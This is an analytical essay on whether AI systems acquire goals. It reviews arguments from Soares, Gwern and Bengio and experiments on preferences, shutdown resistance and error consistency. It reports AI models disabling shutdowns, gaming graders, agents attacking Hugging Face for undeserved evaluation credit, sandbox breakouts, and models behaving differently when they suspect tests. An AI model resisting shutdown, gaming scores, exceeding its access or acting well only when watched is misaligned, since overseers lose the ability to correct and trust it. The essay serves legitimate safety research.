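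To finish long tasks reliably, a system must recover from almost every obstacle it meets. Suppose a system meets an obstacle once in every 20 steps and recovers from each one with probability 0.9. On a task of 200 steps it meets 10 obstacles and finishes about 35 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>). On a task of 2,000 steps it meets 100 and finishes less than once in 30,000 attempts. To finish the longer task 90 per cent of the time, it must recover from about 999 obstacles in every 1,000. Any training method that rewards success at long tasks will therefore favour systems that are very hard to divert.

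Soares adds that the target an AI system pursues may not be the one people chose. Evolution selected early humans for leaving descendants, but what they wanted was food, warmth and admiration, which led to descendants in the conditions of the time. An observer might have concluded that they wanted descendants, until humans invented birth control. In the same way, he expects AI systems to acquire "a tangled web of correlates" of what their programmers intended. If people then try to shut down a system that is good at removing obstacles, they become an obstacle to its goals.

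Critics noticed that the argument depends heavily on Soares's definition of wanting. Suppose a person asks a language model how to reach some outcome, carries out its advice, and asks again after each setback. If software carries out the advice instead, the model and software together count as wanting the outcome under that definition. But the model would just as readily advise someone with the opposite aim, so it can be skilled at getting around obstacles without having a goal of its own. One critic predicted that AI systems would write books with elaborate foreshadowing without having any general goal that persisted across situations.

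A reviewer of Soares's essay accepted the connection between long tasks and wanting, but listed three ways to avoid disaster. A system might also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override the task when the two conflict. Its wants might be structured internally so that betrayal does not become attractive in new situations. Or people could decline to build systems that pursue long tasks alone. The essay discusses none of these in detail.

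The narrow part of his claim has held up well. Agents now complete long software tasks by persisting through failures, as he said they would have to. This doesn't show that they would also persist when their users try to stop them, which matters most for control. A removal firm's best driver will find a way round every closed road, yet turn back if the customer phones to cancel. Whether AI systems would do the same depends on what else training has rewarded.

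### From tools to agents

Perhaps people could get the benefits of very capable AI without giving it tasks to pursue. A "tool AI" would answer questions, classify images or suggest plans, and a person would approve every action. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this arrangement would not last, for two reasons. Agents are better at getting things done, which gives their owners an economic advantage. Agents should also become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and when to look something up.

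The time it takes to approve each step can be enough to make an employer reduce oversight. Suppose a job takes 300 steps and an AI system needs 5 seconds for each. An agent that acts without approval finishes in 25 minutes. If a person spends one minute checking each step, the job takes five hours longer and occupies an employee for that time. The employer may start by having the person check every tenth step, and later only the final result.

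The market in late 2026 largely supports the economic half of this argument. Ordinary subscribers can buy agents that browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts they connect, and software companies give agents whole projects. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, says that AI companies build agents because their users want them. Grace had considered a future in which most demand would be for systems like the early GPT models, which turn one input into one output without trying to bring anything about. Companies still sell such systems, but they sell agents as well.

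Grace's economic argument is stronger when it is about the kind of agent people buy. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in ways nobody foresaw. If determined pursuit of a goal causes expensive accidents, customers have a reason to buy a less determined agent. Competition should then favour agents that do most of what users want with tolerable side effects over agents that maximise something as far as possible. As Grace admits, the favoured agents may still have more agency than is good for society, because some side effects fall on people who are not customers.

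Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers can choose the level so precisely. They argue that AI systems become more driven as training makes them more effective, whether or not their makers want docile tools. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test. o1 showed initiative in choosing its means, but it was still working on the exercise it had received. The commercial evidence as a whole shows that people will give AI systems long tasks and wide access, but not that the systems will keep any goal after the customer closes the account.

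### Scientist AI

If agency is the source of the danger, developers might try to build something extremely capable without it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world but never act to change it. Its first part would generate theories to explain what people have observed, and its second would use those theories to answer questions, giving the probability that each answer is true.

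The system would not commit itself to its favourite theory. Suppose someone asks whether a certain action will cause serious harm. The system gives one theory a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3. The action has a 1 per cent chance of causing harm if the first is right and a 20 per cent chance if the second is. The overall probability is

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.067

If the operator's limit is 5 per cent, the action does not go ahead. A system that relied only on its favourite theory would have reported 1 per cent and allowed it.

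The nearest practical use that Bengio and colleagues foresee for a Scientist AI also relies on this calculation. It could act as a guardrail for ordinary agents, estimating the risk of each action they propose and blocking those above the limit. The group also wants scientists to use it to suggest hypotheses and experiments, and AI researchers to use it to decide how to build more intelligent systems safely.

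Under the Scientist AI proposal, a language model that only predicts text is not enough, because it learns to imitate people, including their dishonesty and their wish to survive. A Scientist AI would instead treat what people write as evidence to explain. If a politician said that a bridge was safe, it would estimate both why the politician said so and whether the bridge was safe.

Several features should keep the system from acquiring goals. Its training objective would not depend on how its answers affected the world, so training would not reward it for influencing events. A system rewarded for accurate election forecasts might otherwise learn to publish self-fulfilling ones. The system could also answer questions about an imagined world in which it did not exist, where its answers could have no effect. Finally, its training objective would have a single best solution, and more computing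 power should bring the system closer to it. Bengio and colleagues say that present systems, by contrast, tend to become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

The most obvious objection is that anyone could turn such a predictor into an agent by adding scaffolding, as developers did with language models. The scaffolding would repeatedly query the predictor for the action most likely to lead to a certain outcome, then carry out that action. The predictor would still have no goals, but the combined system would steer towards the outcome, and would do so more effectively with a better predictor.

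The objection is correct, but the design would still remove much of the danger from goals that training produces by accident. The combined system's goal would be in the question, where people could read it, rather than hidden among billions of weights. The predictor could also report the likely harms of its own plan. The danger from people who ask for the wrong thing, deliberately or not, would remain. Bengio and colleagues expect that some people will want to release dangerous agents, and a safe design cannot stop them from using an unsafe one.

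A deeper objection is that nobody can answer hard enough questions without pursuing something. A scientist chooses which lines of thought to follow, notices dead ends and starts again, which resembles the behaviour that Soares calls wanting. Defenders can point to route planners such as Google Maps, which find excellent routes but have no goal of getting anyone to follow them. But a route planner searches a map that people have given it, whereas a Scientist AI would have to build its own picture of an unfamiliar world. Experiments are needed to find out whether it could do that without acquiring goals. In June 2025, Bengio launched a non-profit called LawZero to develop Scientist AI, while the leading companies went on building agents.

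### Observations that would settle the question

The most direct test would compare a predictor and an agent with similar knowledge on the same tasks. If people using a Scientist AI could match the best agents on work lasting weeks, competence at such work would not require the AI to have goals. If the predictor fell further behind as tasks grew longer, even when its users had plenty of time, the result would favor Soares and Gwern's view.

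Researchers could also look for goals that carry over from one task to another. They might give an agent 1,000 unrelated jobs, each with an easy way to obtain access that the job does not require. An agent whose goals were limited to its assigned job should almost never take that access. Suppose one generation of agents took it in 1 per cent of jobs and the next, better at long tasks, took it in 10 per cent. That would suggest that the agents' persistence in pursuing goals was extending beyond their assigned jobs, particularly if they used the access for similar purposes each time. Tests of whether current models have stable preferences are a first step in this research.

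Cancelling a task partway through would distinguish the obedient driver from the obstacle-remover. The trend in results matters more than any single result. Developers can train agents to stop when told, so a good record could mean either that the agents have no goal beyond the instruction or that they have learned what graders want to see. Højmark and colleagues could help distinguish these explanations by applying their method to models that have completed safety training, and persuading one copy that graders reward carrying on after a cancellation. If that copy still stopped, its willingness to stop would not depend on approval. If it carried on, the safety training would have taught it only what the graders were looking for.

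## What experiments and incidents show about the goals of current AI systems

Researchers have tested whether language models have goals by asking them to choose between outcomes, interrupting their work and measuring how consistent their mistakes are. They have also investigated unplanned incidents in which agents misbehaved. Most of the results have several possible explanations. For example, a model that resists a shutdown may be taking an instruction too literally, imitating a character from fiction, or pursuing a functional goal that nobody assigned.

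### A review of 19 studies

Uuk and colleagues graded the evidence available up to mid-2025 on eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. The 19 studies they used gave 25 results, because some studies dealt with several properties.

Three of the authors separately rated each study as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient on three points: whether it measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would carry over to real use. The majority rating on each point stood. A result with one "insufficient" rating was labelled "speculative". If most ratings were cautionary, the property was labelled "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on what the study had found. If most were reasonable, the label was "highly plausible" or "highly implausible".

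| Property | Results for | Results against | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a score) | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
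| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not mean that the probability is low. Twenty of the 25 results pointed towards a dangerous property, but no study received a "reasonable" rating for how well its results carry over to real use. The only result with a "highly" grade, from Phuong and colleagues, pointed the other way, because models failed tests of situational awareness.

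The verdicts depend on how strict the grading is. With stricter grading, six of the eight properties become speculative. With more generous grading, agency and strategic deception become highly plausible, and the verdict on situational awareness reverses. Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than negative ones, yet even these studies provided only weak support.

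The review's main limitation is its age. The best evidence against situational awareness comes from systems that companies have since replaced, and Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use. The review is more useful for identifying faults in the experiments, many of which later studies could share.

### Choosing between outcomes

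In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked each which it would prefer, accepting only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first.

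They then looked for a set of scores that would explain each model's choices. Each outcome's score is a bell curve with an average μ and a variance σ², which allows for some inconsistency when two outcomes are close. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses *x* with probability Φ(1), or about 84 per cent of the time. If the averages are equal, it chooses *x* half the time.

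The scores predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models had circular preferences, the kind a money pump exploits, in fewer than 1 per cent of the sets of three outcomes sampled. Random choices would be circular in 25 per cent of sets, because two of the eight possible patterns among three outcomes are circular. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time.

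The models had some preferences that no developer would have chosen. Answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that it valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States, and its own well-being more than a middle-class American's. Larger models also gave lower scores to futures in which their preferences had changed greatly. More reassuringly, they tended to give low scores to outcomes in which an AI gained power by physical force. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense", but did not claim that the models were resisting attempts to change those values.

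A consistent ranking doesn't have to reflect the preferences of whoever produces it. A historian could consistently rank 500 outcomes by how much a Victorian bishop would have liked them without sharing any of the bishop's tastes. To learn whether a model's ranking works as a functional goal, researchers have to test whether it holds in new cases and affects what the model does.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote six variations of each of 100 of the original outcomes, three better and three worse. An outcome about a cleaner river, for example, might range from water fit only for boats to water fit for drinking. They then asked models to compare all seven versions with 30 fixed alternatives. A model that prefers a clean river to some alternative should choose the river at least as often when the water is cleaner.

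The rate often did fall. GPT-5.4, another OpenAI model, passed in 41.3 per cent of the comparisons when it answered at once and 58.6 per cent when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini passed in 54.1 and 74.3 per cent. In these tests, reasoning improved consistency more than size did, which conflicts with the idea that coherent values simply grow with scale. But the test is strict, because one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure. If the seven rates were all different and in random order, only one comparison in 5,040 would pass. The models therefore had real preferences of some kind, though less orderly ones than the first study suggested.

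Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models would do better work for an outcome they ranked highly. They first found that seven models ranked outcomes consistently, and scores fitted to the models' choices correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices held back for checking. They then presented writing tasks, such as essays and translations, as a competition. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that was sometimes near the top of that model's ranking and sometimes near the bottom. Three other language models judged the entries without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

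| Comparison | How often the judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for a special effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "You are world-class" against "you are skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The prospect of an outcome the models preferred made almost no difference to the quality of their entries. The models could have done better, since a simple plea for effort improved the entries. They wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful, so they did not ignore consequences altogether. That drop in quality may come from training, because Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to reject.

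This is good evidence that a consistent ranking is not enough to motivate a model, but it does not show that models have no functional goals. A preference might affect which action a model takes without affecting how well it writes, and Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work in which models' advice about donations did follow their preferences. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) compares the preferences models state with those implied by their choices when the results of an action are uncertain. The implied preferences described the models' later actions substantially better. Researchers looking for a model's goals should therefore rely more on its actions than on its answers to a questionnaire. The experiment on OpenAI's o3 relied on actions, showing that late copies of the model broke promises to please their grader.

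### Interrupting a task

In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether models would let people shut them down. Partway through a series of maths problems, each model received a notice that asking for the next problem would cause a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often disabled the shutdown and carried on, sometimes even after an explicit instruction to allow it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so less often.

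Many people took this as a sign of a survival instinct. Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions caused the behavior, because the model had been told both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. They built a similar test and varied the instructions they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, running most versions 1,000 times.

| Instructions and timing | Share of runs in which Gemini complied at once |
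|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| A warning at the start, with an instruction to allow the shutdown | 84% |
| A statement that allowing the shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No warning, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The 7 per cent figure exaggerates the resistance, because the researchers counted everything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in the answers early. The other figures are strong evidence against a general wish to survive. A system with that wish would have had as much reason to resist after the task as during it, and more reason when it learned that a newer model would replace it. In the runs where Gemini was warned and still failed to comply, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the task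 or save its work. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also each complied in all 500 runs under the clearer instructions.

Seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs doesn't prove that a model will never resist. If the true rate were 0.3 per cent, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of this result (0.997<sup>1000</sup>). Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. The DeepMind team tested Palisade's wording and found it less effective than their own. A model whose obedience depends on the exact wording probably has no fixed drive to survive, but its users can't foresee every conflict their instructions might create.

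A member of Palisade's team agreed that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete the task. Researchers still disagree about how reassuring this is. The DeepMind team saw the behavior more as an accident risk than as a sign that the model had its own agenda. A critic replied that the theory of instrumental goals had predicted this behavior, as in Omohundro's example of the chess robot. On this view, a model doesn't need a lasting survival goal, because in each long job it can work out again that a shutdown would interfere with the task.

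Both sides can accept the same data and still disagree about whether developers can rely on an instruction such as "allowing shutdown comes first" to take priority over every task. If they can, clear instructions will correct resistance to shutdown. But models may become less responsive to such instructions as tasks get longer and harder, in which case correcting each fault separately will not be enough. The maths problems can't settle this, because they were short and the models had little to gain by resisting.

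Self-interest is also a poor explanation for some later results. According to Fortune (2026), researchers at the University of California found that models sometimes acted to stop other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying a human tendency to protect others or have a general aversion to harming other agents.

### Wrong goals or noise

An AI system that makes a serious mistake may be pursuing the wrong goal or no particular goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these apart by giving a model the same task many times. Failures that are the same each time are systematic, as they would be if the model had a wrong goal, while failures that vary between attempts look more like noise.

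They divided a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance measures how widely its results scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 14 four times has a bias of 4 and no variance, so its mean squared error is 16. One that answers 6, 14, 6 and 14 averages 10, so it has no bias, but its variance and mean squared error are both 16. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. The CoinRun agent, which kept running past the coin to the end of the level, would have scored close to 0.

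Researchers tested several models from 2025 on science questions, programming problems and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts. Even on a single question, longer attempts were less consistent than shorter ones, though about as accurate. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

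In a simpler experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks had less bias (consistent error) and less variance (inconsistent error), but bias fell faster with size, so the networks learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers concluded that future failures may more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

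The result is a useful correction to the idea that intelligence automatically makes a system single-minded. But error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a system becomes more dependable. If a model's bias falls from 50 to 2 and its variance from 50 to 8, its total error falls from 100 to 10, but its error-incoherence rises from 50 to 80 per cent. Developers can also reduce variance fairly easily. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers to the same question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. An agent usually can't undo an action and try again, but it can check its work.

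The tasks also had known right answers, and the researchers believed that the scoring matched what people wanted. They acknowledge that if developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could come to dominate as models improve. Their results are therefore more informative about how models fail at well-defined tasks than about goals that training produces by rewarding the wrong behaviour. Variation in a system's methods also doesn't always mean that it has no goal, since a burglar might try a different window each night while always intending to break in.

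### A warning from research on apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", meaning the hidden pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and was famous for signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. When he recorded and counted everything Nim signed, he found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the right signs, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking repeatedly for an orange.

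Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, argue that many studies of AI rely on striking anecdotes, often lack a proper comparison group, and describe behaviour in words that assume a motive. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired and deceived a worker to get past a CAPTCHA. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher had suggested the hiring website and did the browsing for the model. In a study of cheating at chess, o3 tried to rewrite the position in 74 per cent of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as cheating. But the study's definition also covered unexpected moves, which may have been just bad moves.

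One proposed comparison would help explain the shutdown results. Researchers would instruct a model to recommend one dessert, tell it that another is better, and measure how often it wavers. A model instructed both to solve every problem and to shut itself down faces a similar conflict, but its wavering makes headlines as a possible threat to humanity. If models waver equally often in both cases, conflicting instructions mainly explain the shutdown result. If they resist shutdown more often, something about the shutdown itself needs explaining.

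Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model to an actor. Someone who plays a gangster convincingly on stage is not therefore violent at home, and a model's behaviour in an elaborate fictional scenario may likewise reveal little about what it does elsewhere. The comparison is a good reason not to infer a lasting goal from one such scenario. But as with Boudry's explanation of why models appear to deceive, an imitation can still do real damage if the model has real tools.

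Critics could object that AI systems, unlike the apes, improve from year to year, and Summerfield and colleagues concede this. They also say that AI systems might scheme in future and that this danger should be taken seriously. Some researchers have since run experiments with better controls, and the results do not all support the sceptics. The DeepMind experiment made a survival instinct look less likely, but the o3 study made an unintended goal look more likely.

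### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, many OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 agents took part in the attack, and their main motive seems to have been to understand how the evaluation scored them. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that agents spent days trying to get credit for results that did not deserve it.

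Those who think that machines have only the purposes people give them can read this as an assigned objective pursued too far. People set up the evaluation and told the agents to do well in it. The agents seemed to be pursuing only better results, and explaining that doesn't require a wish to survive or to rule anyone. On this reading, the agents resembled Wiener's bottle factory, and the remedy is to set clearer limits and supervise the agents more closely.

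Those who expect training to produce unintended goals can point out that OpenAI wanted to learn how capable the agents were, and undeserved credit made the evaluation useless for that. If the agents had been pursuing what their developers wanted, they would have had no reason to seek undeserved credit. The late copies of o3 also sided with the grader against the developers, which makes it more believable that training had taught these agents to seek a high score, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

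On both readings, the agents had a functional goal that did not match what the developers wanted. The readings differ on where that goal came from and how widely it would apply. If it came from the wording of the evaluation, it should disappear when the wording changes, but if it came from training, it should reappear wherever the agents expect somebody to score them. One incident can't settle this, and the investigators had to infer the agents' motives partly from what the agents wrote, which may not reflect what produced their behaviour.

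The agents' efforts in this incident lasted for days and served a recognisable aim, so noise alone can't explain them. A goal as ordinary as getting a good score was enough to cause a serious attack on another company. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence.

### Fewer violations, and more suspicion

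Figures that Anthropic released in November 2026 suggest that developers can greatly reduce unsafe behaviour. The company placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit what an agent can reach, and checked whether they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 per cent for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 and 3.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

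This large improvement counts against the idea that models must become harder to restrain as they become more capable. It fits Boudry's comparison with breeding, since a developer saw an unwanted trait and later versions showed much less of it. However, the models differ in many ways, so it is unclear from the figures which change in training was responsible, or whether training removed a goal or only taught the model when not to act on it.

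Mythos 5.2 also stated more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model suspects a test in 90 per cent of scenarios and never breaks the rules in those, but breaks them in 31 per cent of the others. Its overall rate is 3.1 per cent (0.1 × 0.31), the same as that of a second model that breaks the rules 3.1 per cent of the time whether or not it suspects a test. In real use, where there may be less to arouse suspicion, the first model could break the rules up to ten times as often as the second. Nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 resembles the first model.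 A model that suspects a test may behave well for the same reasons that it would behave well anywhere, but the overall rate isn't enough to tell whether it does.

### Telling imitation from a stable goal

Researchers could separate the main explanations for resistance to shutdown by independently varying what the model reads and when the shutdown comes. The model would read a dramatic story about engineers who want to destroy a troublesome AI in half of the runs, and a dull notice about routine maintenance in the other half. Within each half, the shutdown would come before the task was finished in some runs and afterwards in the rest.

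| Situation | If the model imitates stories about AI | If it pursues the task | If it has a survival goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic story, task unfinished | Resists | Resists | Resists |
| Dramatic story, task finished | Resists | Complies | Resists |
| Dull notice, task unfinished | Complies | Resists | Resists |
| Dull notice, task finished | Complies | Complies | Resists |

Most headlines come from the situation in the first row, where all three explanations predict the same behaviour. The DeepMind team's results favour the middle explanation for 2025 models. Newer agents that work for days have more to lose from an interruption, so the experiment is worth repeating on them. The results may also be mixed, since a model could pursue its task more stubbornly when the story encourages it to.

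A different experiment could test whether a model is imitating films or pursuing a functional goal. Researchers could write a scenario in which the dramatic action expected of a film's rogue AI does nothing to help the task, but tedious paperwork does. A model that imitates films should still choose the dramatic action, while one with a functional goal should choose the paperwork and find another route if the researchers block it. Under the behavioural test by which a chess program has a goal, changing methods to reach the same outcome is better evidence than any threatening speech.

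Summerfield and colleagues recommend tracing harmful behaviour to its source in pre-training, later training or the prompt. Developers could train two models that differ only in whether their training text includes stories about AI systems that resist people. If only the model trained on the stories resisted, imitation would be the likely cause. If both began to resist only after reinforcement learning on long tasks, that training would more likely be the cause. Training two large models would be expensive, but smaller ones might be enough.

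A stronger test of whether a goal is stable would give an agent many unrelated jobs in which pursuing the goal set back its work. In each job, the agent might be able to learn how a grader scores its work, but only by giving up some of its progress. If it kept making that sacrifice, even in jobs where nobody would score the result, it would be pursuing something more lasting than its instructions. Researchers should report separately the runs in which the agent showed no suspicion of a test, though there may be few of them. If the agent showed suspicion in 96 per cent of 1,000 runs, only 40 would remain, and 40 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of about 7 per cent.
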